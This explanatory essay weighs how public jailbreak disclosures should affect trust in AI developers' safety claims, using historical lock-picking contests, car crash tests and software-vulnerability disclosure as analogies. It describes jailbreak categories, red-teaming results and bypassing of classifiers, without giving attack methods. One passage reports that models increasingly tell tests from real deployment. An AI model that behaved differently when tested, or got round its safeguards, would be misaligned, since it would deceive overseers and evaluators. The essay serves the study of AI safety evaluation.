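# Public disclosure of jailbreaks and trust in AI developers' safety claims

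## What a safety claim says and what a public failure can show

A safety claim is a producer's public statement about how its product resists failure or misuse. Lockmakers, car manufacturers and makers of voting machines have all made such claims, and outsiders have tested them by making the products fail in public. Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make safety claims too, for instance that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Outsiders test these claims mostly by jailbreaking, which means finding prompts that make the model do what its developer meant to prevent. Many of them publish the result. How much the result should change what regulators and customers believe depends on exactly what the company claimed and what the outsider showed, and public arguments about jailbreaks are often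 unclear about both.

### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers usually combine several. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the main kinds. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers during the conversation and block those they flag as harmful. The company also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. Each safeguard can be bypassed, but developers hope that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by another.

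Classifiers block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, so the developer has to decide which errors it prefers. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this deliberate over-blocking a safety margin. As a result, honest users get needless refusals. The margin also means that someone can bypass a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with one technique.

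*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition of a universal jailbreak. The technique must work reliably, work on the vast majority of queries in a domain, and draw out highly detailed and specific harmful information. The paper sets these conditions because it is concerned with non-experts trying to carry out a long technical process. Such a person cannot check the answers, needs help at many separate steps, and would make no progress with general knowledge.

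Testers still need a numerical threshold before they can check a claim about the "vast majority". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one domain of misuse. A tester with a cut-off of 90% could run the same attacks and report fewer universal jailbreaks. Severity is even less well defined. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed scale for it, and has proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it.

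Red-teaming is trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes it as the primary approach to testing AI models. Under full disclosure, a person who finds a flaw publishes its details, whether or not the producer has fixed it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the producer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Some producers run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and some have testers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to publish.

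Other researchers publish their results but not their methods. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, withhold their exact prompts, templates and code, and retain the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This keeps attackers from copying the method, but it also means that an ordinary reader who doubts the developer has to trust the tester instead.

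### Three forms of safety claim

To make an absolute claim is to say that a product is safe, without qualification. Sir Walter Marshall, who chaired Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, made one in 1984 about the flasks used to carry spent nuclear fuel by train. He told a television interviewer that they were "ultra, ultra safe" and that people "shouldn't worry at all", according to IFLScience's *On July 17, 1984, millions of people tuned in*. One leaking flask would refute that, no matter how rare the leak was or how much trouble someone had taken to cause it. Anthropic avoids absolute claims about its models, and states that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model.

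A developer making a comparative claim says that its product is safer than an earlier or rival one, and a single jailbreak does not refute this. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. He reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried, but that it needed about 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The newer model was far harder to break, even though the team succeeded. To refute the claim that a model is safer than its predecessor, someone has to attack both with similar skill and show that the new one can be jailbroken as quickly.

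Davies calls the time needed to jailbreak a model a rough metric, and the 10-minute attack used a public technique that his team already knew. Results also vary by domain. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A new model can therefore be safer against bioweapons misuse, as its developer claims, and still be easy to jailbreak, as a stranger on social media says.

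Maple and colleagues deal with part of this by testing each model twice, first with plain harmful prompts and then with the same prompts in jailbreak form. They define the difference as the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

Across eight models with publicly downloadable weights, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak attack to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Two models can have the same baseline and very different gaps, so "safer" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies whether it means a lower baseline or a smaller gap. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues caution that these models may be robust, but may instead have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused them simply because they looked like jailbreaks.

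A search-bounded claim is a report of a search and its results. Sharma and colleagues reported that red-teamers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours on an early system with classifiers, and that none found a universal jailbreak that extracted information in similar detail to an unguarded model for most of the target queries. Anthropic made the same kind of claim about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, based on more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

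A universal jailbreak found later weakens the conclusion readers drew from such a sentence, that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but it does not make the sentence itself false. Only evidence about the search could do that, such as evidence that a tester had found a universal jailbreak and the company left it out, or that the company had inflated the hours.

A search that finds no universal jailbreaks makes high discovery rates implausible but leaves lower ones open. Suppose testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour. If that rate were above about one per 1,000 hours, a 3,000-hour search would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. If 10,000 members of the public then spent an hour each on the model, a rate just under one per 1,000 hours would produce about ten successes. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers differ in skill and copy one another,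 but it explains how "none found in 3,000 hours" and "found in the first week" can both be true.

The date of the search matters for the same reason. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged that AISI had already made early progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In the same article, Sally Vincent of the security firm Exabeam warned that claims of jailbreak resistance describe a single moment. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they add that this "does not guarantee security".

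### Trust, and where it becomes visible

Trusting a safety claim means acting on it without checking it oneself. Nearly everyone, including regulators, does this with complex products. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) studied how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. The agency delegates much of the technical judgement to engineers employed by the manufacturers, because its own staff lack the hands-on knowledge. There were about three of these deputies for each FAA certification employee in 1980, and eleven by 1992. Downer concludes that because the agency cannot fully assess the aeroplanes, it in effect assesses the people who build them.

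Such reliance rests on two beliefs that can fail separately. Trust in competence is the belief that the producer can build and test the product as well as it claims. Trust in honesty is the belief that the producer reports what it knows, including bad news. A jailbreak is initially evidence about competence, but it becomes evidence about honesty if the company turns out to have known of the weakness and kept quiet. Honesty can also come into question when no safeguard has failed. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, in the week it launched Fable 5, Anthropic walked back covert limits on the model's capabilities after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

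For a regulator in the FAA's position, losing trust in a manufacturer's honesty ought to be worse than losing trust in its competence. The agency can respond to doubts about competence by asking for more tests, but those are of little use if the manufacturer hides results.

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, and every substitute measure has a defect. Surveys record what people say, which may have little to do with what they do. Purchases record behaviour, but customers may keep buying from a company they distrust because the product is useful or the alternatives look no better. Share prices move within hours, and an event study can measure the movement by comparing the price with the one investors would have expected without the event. The result, however, mixes trust with guesses about fines and lost sales. Regulators show their trust through what they demand or forbid, from extra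 paperwork to a ban, but they also answer to statutes and politicians. Any of these measures may also register spillover, a change in trust in rival producers after one producer's failure is exposed.

### Why people who watch the same test disagree

Marshall gave his assurance just after a test in which the Generating Board crashed a diesel train head-on into one of its flasks at a hundred miles an hour, while millions watched on television. The train was wrecked, but the flask stayed intact and lost very little pressure. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote Marshall as saying that people who still had doubts were "not going to be convinced by anything".

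The crash was meant to persuade, which made it closer to a display than to an experiment. People who run an experiment don't know how it will come out. The Board's engineers had good reason to know, and IFLScience notes that more conventional tests could have taught them nearly everything the crash did. Viewers saw one flask survive one collision. To conclude that the flasks were safe, they also had to assume that this flask was like the others in service, and that a head-on collision at that speed is about the worst thing a flask will meet. A public failure is limited evidence in the same way. A screenshot of a jailbroken chatbot shows one answer, but not whether the answer is correct, whether the trick works twice, or whether a weaker model would have given the same help.

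Sociologists of technology have studied this gap since the 1980s. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) summarises two of the founding arguments. Trevor Pinch held that tests are to technology what experiments are to science. Donald MacKenzie examined the testing of intercontinental missiles between California and the Marshall Islands, where someone has to judge whether an accurate landing near a Pacific atoll is a good guide to a wartime flight. MacKenzie (1988), in *'Micro' Versus 'Macro' Sociologies of Science and Technology*, calls this kind of move from a local result to a general one "always potentially problematic", with missile accuracy figures as his example. He argues that tests can always be challenged on such grounds, but that people mostly accept them because accredited practitioners share conventions about what counts as adequate testing. Jailbreak testers have few such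 conventions yet, which helps explain why their results are disputed so much.

Even in a mature field, it is hard to show that test results will hold in the real world. In *Epistemological Chicken*, Downer (2009) describes how engineers certify a jet engine against bird strikes. They run it at full climbing power and fire in a four-pound bird at 200 knots, then a volley of eight smaller birds, then sixteen smaller still. Critics object that aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replies that a faster bird would stress the blades less, which the pilots' association calls an unproven assumption. Critics also point out that the tests never use large birds in volleys, although geese fly in flocks, and that one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas. Downer calls the safety of modern air travel indisputable, but he argues that no laboratory test fully reproduces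 the world, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of relevance, and that long experience in service provides knowledge that testing cannot.

This difficulty is greater in red-teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) stresses that the design of test prompts reflects choices about context, although developers often present the prompts as objective. Maple and colleagues sent each model a single text message at a time, so their figures do not cover long conversations or models that use tools. Language models may also behave differently because they are being tested, whereas a jet engine does not behave differently because a bird was fired from a cannon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that models distinguish tests from real deployment more often than they did a year before, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until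 after release.

Search-bounded claims also face what Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, call the experimenter's regress, in which one cannot be sure that a test was done properly until one knows what the right outcome was. Their example is the Patriot missile, which the US fired at Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Early reports gave it a success rate of 100%. As government agencies looked harder, the estimate fell to 60%, then to 25% "with confidence", then to 9% "with complete confidence", and by April 1992 it was near zero. The low figures count only the hits that investigators could be sure of, so they do not show that the other shots missed. Similarly, when red-teamers find nothing, either the safeguards are strong or the red-teamers were not good enough, and one cannot tell which without already knowing whether there was anything to find.

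People far from the work tend to miss all of this. Harry Collins argues in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that scientific work looks more decisively right or wrong from further away, so outsiders can be more certain than insiders. Davies describes something similar with jailbreaks, saying that every model looks easy to break on social media, while breaking one looks very hard in some company papers.

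What people take a result to show depends on the question they bring to it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, described Fable 5 as having guardrails to ensure that "it can't be used to create cyberattacks", and reported that people had got round them within days. The post was judging an absolute claim, that the model could not be misused in this way. Anthropic classed every jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor and maintained that nobody had found a universal one, a narrower claim that covers only what people had found so far.

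### How far one failure should move confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way of working out what a failure should mean to a given observer. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Take someone who is 70% confident that a new model's safeguards are strong, and who gives the remaining 30% to their being weak. In launch week, somebody publishes a minor jailbreak. With so many people trying, the observer thinks this had a probability of 0.80 even if the safeguards are strong, and 0.98 if they are weak. The revised confidence is

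(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.98) = 0.56 / 0.854 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. Now suppose that somebody instead publishes a universal jailbreak within hours, an event with a probability of 0.10 if the safeguards are strong and 0.60 if they are weak:

(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

Confidence falls to 28%. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the event's probabilities with strong and weak safeguards. A minor jailbreak is nearly as likely with strong safeguards as with weak ones, so it barely helps to tell them apart, whereas the universal one is six times as likely with weak safeguards. On the same assumptions, a launch week with no jailbreak has a probability of 0.20 with strong safeguards and 0.02 with weak ones. It would have raised confidence to about 96%, a much larger change than the minor jailbreak caused.

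Observers can follow this rule and still reach very different conclusions, because they must first judge whether a jailbreak was minor or universal and which claim to test. One observer might take the company to have promised that no jailbreak was possible. If that promise were true, the probability of any jailbreak would be zero, so even the minor jailbreak lowers that observer's confidence in the promise from 70% to zero.

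## Locks and cars, 1851 to 1997

A banker who bought a lock in 1850 could not tell by looking whether a thief could open it. Advertisements were little help, since Victorian readers expected them to exaggerate. Churchill (2015), in *Spectacles of Security*, explains that the makers of expensive locks turned instead to contests in which a rival or another skilled person tried to pick the lock without damaging it. If the lock survived, its maker had better evidence of its security than his own word.

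Two firms did especially well out of this. Bramah & Co., which had patented its lock in 1785, kept a padlock in its Piccadilly shop window with a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Chubb & Son sold the "detector lock", patented in 1818, which showed its owner when somebody had tried to pick it. According to Slate (2015), a convicted housebreaker worked on one in the hope of parole and eventually returned it unpicked. Slate adds that the two firms' names were for years almost synonyms for perfect security. The evidence for such security was thin. Churchill's list of selected contests has one attempt on a Bramah lock before 1851 and three on Chubb's, and Chubb arranged contests in the early 1830s to quash rumours that local locksmiths had already picked its locks.

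### The London trials of 1851

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851 to represent Day & Newell, an American competitor of the British lockmakers, at the Great Exhibition. In America he had sold locks by showing bank managers how easily he could pick the ones they had. At the exhibition he told a group of scientific men that all British locks were easy to pick, and opened a Chubb lock in front of them within minutes. People who had not been there doubted that the demonstration was fair, so he arranged another.

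*Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (Hobbs and Dodd, 1853) prints a letter from eleven people who watched Hobbs pick a Chubb lock. Hobbs supplied material for the book and corrected its proofs, so it is hardly neutral, although it also prints replies from both British firms. The lock was on the door of a strong-room in Westminster, built to hold valuable papers. Hobbs opened it within 25 minutes and, when asked, relocked it with his instruments in seven. He had told Chubb about the trial the day before, but nobody from the firm came. The two sides had agreed no terms, so Chubb could go on disputing the result, partly on the ground that Hobbs might have had access to the lock beforehand. According to Churchill, the firm was still writing to the press about it in 1890.

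Bramah & Co. did agree terms with Hobbs for a trial. The firm fixed its padlock in a block of wood, leaving only the keyhole and hasp within reach, and gave him thirty days alone with it in an upstairs room. Three arbitrators, two English and one American, oversaw the trial, and the key stayed under seal. Hobbs began on 24 July, paused while the parties argued about inspections, and showed the arbitrators the open lock on 23 August. He had spent 51 hours on it over 16 days. A week later the arbitrators tried the key, found that it still worked, and concluded that Hobbs had picked the lock without damaging it.

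The firm paid the 200 guineas under protest. It complained that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and that he had screwed an apparatus to the surrounding wood, which no thief could do to an iron door without discovery. It then took the padlock apart and said it was worse than the locks the firm now sold, because it was about forty years old, had iron parts where newer locks had steel, and had a keyhole three times too large. All of this may have been true, but the firm had publicly offered the padlock as a challenge and, by its own account, had not looked inside it for many years.

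### Whether picking a lock resembled burglary

The Exhibition's jury on locks refused to rank them. It doubted that picking a lock under conditions that rarely arise in ordinary life was a fair test of its security. Hobbs and Dodd replied by citing a lecture Chubb himself had given in January 1851, in which he described burglars watching a house constantly, bribing the servants and taking impressions for false keys. The lecture is good evidence that burglars were patient, but the ones Chubb described got in with copied keys, so it does little to show that burglars picked locks.

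Churchill argues that the contests tested locks too harshly, because a burglar does not get 16 days alone with a lock, and too leniently, because a burglar may use force. Edmund Beckett Denison, who designed locks, saw little use in one that defied "all the arts of polite lock-picking" if a thief could tear out its insides. The safe-maker George Price looked for a case in which a thief had picked a good modern lock and found none. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings, and only two involved picking. The thieves who stole bullion from railway safes in 1855 opened the Chubb locks with copies of the original keys.

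Hobbs refuted the claim that the locks were unpickable, but he did little to weaken the more useful claim that a burglar would not get in by picking them. A banker who threw out a Chubb lock in 1851 because of newspaper reports was probably worrying about the wrong risk.

The results also depended heavily on who tried to pick the lock, and some contemporaries thought Hobbs too gifted to represent even a professional burglar. Bramah's representative later said that Hobbs's best workman had failed to open an ordinary Bramah box lock, and that another man had kept a cellar-door lock for a year without opening it. The same caution applies to Hobbs's own product, the Day & Newell lock. In September 1851 a locksmith named Garbutt examined one in pieces, spent thirty days trying to pick it after it was reassembled, and returned it unopened. The Exhibition jury was reluctant to compare locks, but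 it said that the American lock seemed impregnable. Garbutt's failure was roughly the same kind of evidence that had supported Bramah's reputation until that summer.

### Whether to publish the weakness, and what followed

Some people accused the lock-pickers of teaching burglars their trade. *The Times* feared that a taste for lock-picking would spread among the wrong class, and some journalists left the methods out of their reports. Hobbs and Dodd called the worry a fallacy. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and already knew more than any book could teach them. They argued that dishonest people would be the first to exploit a weak lock, so secrecy kept only honest owners from learning of the weakness. They compared the case to reports on the adulteration of London milk, which had told milkmen nothing new but had made customers a little more cautious. They also expected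 open discussion to push inventors to make better locks.

This is close to the modern case for full disclosure, but the book did not disclose everything. A footnote mentions that a thief with occasional access to an open lock might make a false key for it, but omits the method because it is "not advisable to publish".

Secrecy would have protected little, because the method Hobbs used was old. Many years earlier, somebody had advertised that he would open Bramah locks for owners who had lost their keys. That threatened sales, and within weeks one of Bramah's employees had devised an improvement. The *Encyclopædia Britannica* explained the whole affair nearly twenty years before the Exhibition but considered the problem solved by the improvement, and hardly anyone gave the method further thought. Hobbs mostly added a demonstration with named witnesses, which the newspapers eagerly reported.

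The lockmakers responded quickly. Chubb bought the patent for a device that obstructed picking instruments, fitted it to all its locks, and brought out three improved models. Bramah & Co. put a new padlock in its window with a new offer of 200 guineas, but later removed the lock. Hobbs and Dodd say the firm withdrew the challenge because somebody applied to try it. The firm maintained it had left the lock in the window for four months and removed it because men and boys kept pestering the shop. Patent applications for locks also rose in the 1850s, although an 1852 law had encouraged patent applications of all kinds.

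Churchill went through Chubb's accounts and found that the contests had little immediate effect on sales. By 1860–61, the firm's sales revenue had roughly doubled in ten years, partly because the economy was growing. But Churchill also thinks that the contests helped sell new locks, even for firms that had lost, by making old ones look obsolete. People bought more locks even though they had stopped believing that any lock was unpickable. This seems to have helped the whole trade, including newcomers who had struggled to compete with the two famous names.

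Churchill argues that years of public lock-picking contests led makers to concentrate on locks and neglect the safes around them. The weakness showed in 1865, when burglars broke into a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London. They hammered wedges into the frame of the safe and wrenched the door open without attacking the lock. By 1870 the contests had almost disappeared.

### Nader, General Motors and the law of 1966

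The lock trials led to changes in products but not in the law. The best-known exposé of a car helped to change the law, although its case against the car did not hold up well.

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the American lawyer Ralph Nader accused carmakers of neglecting dangers that they could have designed out. In the first chapter, he argued that the rear suspension of early Chevrolet Corvairs, made by General Motors (GM), could make the car go out of control in a turn. GM had private detectives investigate him, and the company's president apologised at a Senate hearing in 1966 after this became public. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year.

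Until then American buyers had depended largely on what the makers told them. The Act let the federal government set minimum safety standards for new cars, and the first took effect in 1968. The makers still certify their own cars, so their word still matters, but they now certify against a published standard and the government can check their claims. Recalls also became common. *The Rationale for Regulation* counts more than 82 million American-made vehicles and more than 17 million foreign ones in recalls that involved the federal safety agency between 1966 and 1982.

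In 1972 that agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published a study comparing the early Corvair's handling with that of other cars of the period. The agency concluded that the Corvair handled at least as well as some of them and was not abnormally likely to go out of control or roll over. Nader rejected the study. If the study was right, his most famous example, which had helped bring about the law, was a bad one.

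This weakens the case for the law less than it seems to, because the Act addressed Nader's wider complaint that carmakers judged the safety of their own products and nobody checked. That complaint did not depend on the Corvair, and the Act neither banned the car nor ruled on its suspension. GM then gave legislators a reason to doubt its honesty by hiring detectives to investigate Nader, and no later finding about rear suspensions could remove that doubt. It is hard to say how much the scandal mattered, because senators had begun hearings on car safety before Nader's book came out.

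A contested exposure can lead to a sound rule, so the passing of a law is weak evidence that the exposure behind it was accurate. The manufacturer whose product served as the example may have lost sales and reputation unfairly, and a study seven years later does little to restore them.

### Published crash tests

A minimum standard does not help a buyer choose between two cars that both meet it. In its New Car Assessment Program, NHTSA crashed about 37 new vehicles a year into a fixed barrier at 35 miles an hour and gave the results to the press and public. The agency said it aimed to raise public awareness, not to set a new standard. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that the results compare only vehicles of the same class. A good score for a small car does not mean that it will protect its driver as well as a large car would.

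European car buyers had even less information about safety. According to Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars, manufacturers ran their own crash tests before 1997, but they followed no common standard and did not publish the results. Euro NCAP, an independent testing programme, published its first ratings in February 1997. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* gives the scores of the seven small cars in that first round, out of four stars for protecting adult occupants. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100, a top seller, got one.

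Carmakers attacked the tests. The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) reports that they said they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass, and that nobody could produce a four-star car. Five months later Volvo's S40 got four stars, which disproved the second claim. If the makers had said only that four stars would be expensive, one successful car would not have proved them wrong.

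The Rover 100 is the obvious candidate for a car withdrawn because of a crash test. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that the dashboard and steering column flew towards the dummy and made the airbag useless. It also reports that sales "tanked" and that Rover took the car off sale six months after the results appeared, but it gives no sales figures. The two-star cars stayed on sale. Buyers may have punished only the worst result, or Rover may have been about to drop the car anyway, since it was a revised version of the 1980 Austin Metro.

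There is better evidence that Euro NCAP's star ratings reflected how safe cars were. The European Commission reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. Nobody showed a similar link for the lock contests, where a lock's resistance to Hobbs was very weak evidence that it would stop a burglar. The Commission also notes that manufacturers were at first very hostile to Euro NCAP, but several later advertised its stars. By the programme's twentieth anniversary, nine out of ten cars sold in Europe had a rating, according to The Courier.

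### Whether publicity moved sales or share prices

*Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives* (2014), a conference paper, starts from the premise that buyers and makers should respond to published crash tests only if buyers lack safety information they could not otherwise get. A null result is therefore ambiguous, because buyers may have ignored the tests, or the results may have matched what they already believed.

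*Crash Test Dummies* (Pruitt and Hoffer, 2004) found that showing high-speed crash tests on the NBC programme *Dateline* affected neither market shares nor share prices. The tests were run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They were informative, since within each class of car the ratings correlated closely with injury claims. The paper offers two explanations for the lack of response. The way the programme presented the tests may have been at fault, and buyers' own estimates of safety already tended to match how well cars did in crashes, which would have given viewers little reason to react.

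A survey of dealers suggests the opposite. In May 2013 IIHS published results for small sport-utility vehicles in a new frontal test. Only the Subaru Forester got the top rating, and the Jeep Patriot was among those rated poor. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* compares the week before the announcement with the week after. Forester sales rose by 14% and sales of all Subarus by 11%. Among Subaru dealers, 77% said that customers had mentioned the company's performance in recent crash tests, compared with 12% of Jeep dealers. The institute's president said "Safety sells" in *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*.

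The bad rating, however, seems to have barely affected Jeep's sales. Patriot sales fell by 2%, which the study treats as no change. The 14% deserves some caution, because the comparison uses only two weeks of dealer-reported sales and the institute that ran the survey has an interest in showing that its ratings matter.

*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race* (Duong and Scott, 2025) has a much stronger design. It separates the effect of the IIHS Top Safety Pick award from the quality of the car by using yearly changes in the award's criteria. A car with the same underlying test results can win under one year's criteria and miss out under another's. A simple comparison of sales would mislead, because safe cars may also be better in other ways. Among new vehicles registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019, the award was associated with about 11% more demand for a model, which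 would raise a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. As a check, Duong and Scott applied the criteria of earlier years and found no significant effect. They caution that the 11% is not purely a consumer response, because makers and dealers promote the award.

That promotion may explain why the studies found that awards raised sales but found no visible damage from *Dateline* or the Patriot's rating. Makers pay to advertise their awards and keep quiet about poor ratings. This is only a guess, since the studies covered different tests and years, and the dealer survey, which compared a good rating directly with a bad one, covered only two weeks of sales.

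Investors have not reacted much to recalls either, which usually cost a company more than a bad test result does. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an event study of 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016, found no significant effect on share prices in the days around the announcement. Older research was more mixed. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found large losses from 63 recalls, for competitors as well as for the company at fault, but Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) saw problems in their data and methods and redid the analysis. *The Rationale for Regulation* casts doubt on whether recalls punish makers enough to deter them from selling unsafe cars. On average, share prices recovered about a week after a recall. Lasting losses were largely confined to 1977–78, when the government enforced the rules vigorously, and to Chrysler, which was already vulnerable.

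Carmakers may improve their cars even if few buyers react to crash-test results, provided that they expect buyers to react or want a rating they can advertise. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says 30 Years of Crash Testing Have Saved Nearly 50,000 Lives* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that vehicle improvements driven by its tests prevented 48,352 deaths between 1999 and 2024. The institute was assessing its own programme, and the estimate depends on how many of those improvements carmakers would have made anyway.

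## Software flaws and the dispute over publishing them, 1988 to 2010

Reading about how Hobbs picked a Bramah lock did not give a burglar the rare skill needed to do it. With software, someone who finds a security flaw (a programming mistake that lets an attacker do what the system should prevent) can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw automatically. Schneier (2001) pointed out in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that anyone can then run the exploit without understanding it, and that it can be copied for free. Publishing a software flaw can therefore do far more harm than publishing a lock's weakness, but it can also do more good, because a software company, or vendor, can send all its customers a correction, called a patch.

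### Private reports and the start of Bugtraq

In November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread across the early internet and disabled many of its machines. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found flaws reported them to the centre, which checked them, alerted the vendors and said nothing publicly until a fix was ready.

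This let vendors decide when flaws were published. If a company never produced a fix, the flaw stayed unpublished, and Schneier writes that many flaws went unfixed for years as a result. He adds that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or ran smear campaigns against those who did.

In 1993 Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list, which README's *From subversives to CEOs* describes as an informal, public place where anyone could post flaws and discuss what to do about them. In April 1994 its members argued about whether CERT/CC was useful. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, agreed with another member that the centre's advisories were too vague. The advisories named a faulty program and the vendors that had patched it, but often left readers unsure what the bug was. Many versions of the Unix operating system shared old code, so an administrator whose version was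 not mentioned could not tell whether it had the same hole.

Vixie (1994) replied that warning vendors about a hole before everybody knew of it was a good service. But in the sequence he called typical, many attackers were already using the hole when somebody reported it, and some vendors then ignored the warning. If that sequence was typical, secrecy kept the details from administrators more than from attackers. In the same thread, Simmons (1994) quoted a member who hoped that the usual time from discovery to widespread fixing would fall from years to months, or even weeks.

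Full disclosure was meant to embarrass vendors into fixing flaws. Researchers posted flaws on Bugtraq, computer magazines wrote about them, and vendors rushed out patches so that they could issue press releases about how quickly they had responded. Schneier argued that the posts had to be detailed because a vendor could deny a vague report and dismiss a technical description without working code as "theoretical". Working code also let customers check that a patch fixed the flaw. An article from the computing association USENIX (1999) adds that if one person has found a flaw, somebody else probably has too or soon will. On that view, an administrator is better off knowing about a flaw even if it has no patch.

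The USENIX column *Network Police Blotter* disputed this, arguing that vendors that cared about security would patch anyway, that the others would probably still not care, and that the evidence was contradictory. The researchers' motives were also mixed, though a self-interested report can still be correct. Schneier complained about companies that published flaws to sell their own products, and Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* shows that open publication helped hackers of the 1990s establish themselves as employable security experts.

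In October 2000, CERT/CC made a partial concession to its critics. It announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after they were first reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It allowed exceptions, for instance when attackers were already using a flaw or the threat was especially serious.

### "Information anarchy"

Schneier explained the disagreement with a graph of the danger from one flaw over time, which he called the window of exposure. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw, rises as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes an exploit. It falls once the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many people do not install it. The total exposure is the area under the curve. People who favour secrecy want to keep the curve low, while people who favour publication will accept a higher peak to make it shorter. Which policy gives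 the smaller area depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw and how quickly the vendor would have acted without pressure, and nobody had good figures for either.

The dispute reached a critical point in 2001, after a series of destructive worms. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) argued the vendors' case. Scott Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. He said that the worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda had all used flaws for which step-by-step instructions had already been published. The worms used the published techniques, and some even had the same file names and code as the instructions.

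Culp also argued that publication did not achieve its supporters' aims. Administrators did not need to know how a flaw worked to install a patch, he wrote, any more than a person needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. Publicity had not made them install patches either. Vendors had released fixes long before the worms appeared, in some cases up to a year before, but few people had applied them. He wanted researchers to work with the vendor until a patch was ready, and then to publish what the flaw affected and how users could protect themselves, without instructions for exploiting it.

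The copied code is strong evidence that published exploits helped the people who wrote the worms, but much weaker evidence against publishing a description of a flaw. The Register's *MS says stop discussing hack exploits* (2001) made the same distinction. It agreed with Culp about exploit code, but noted that details of a flaw can help people reduce the risk before a patch exists.

Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier answered that there was a fire, since the flaws existed whether or not anyone published them. To show how secrecy affects customers, he cited the researcher Niels Ferguson, who had found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the attack theoretical and maintained that the system was secure. A company thinking of buying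 the system had to trust either Ferguson or Intel without being able to check either claim.

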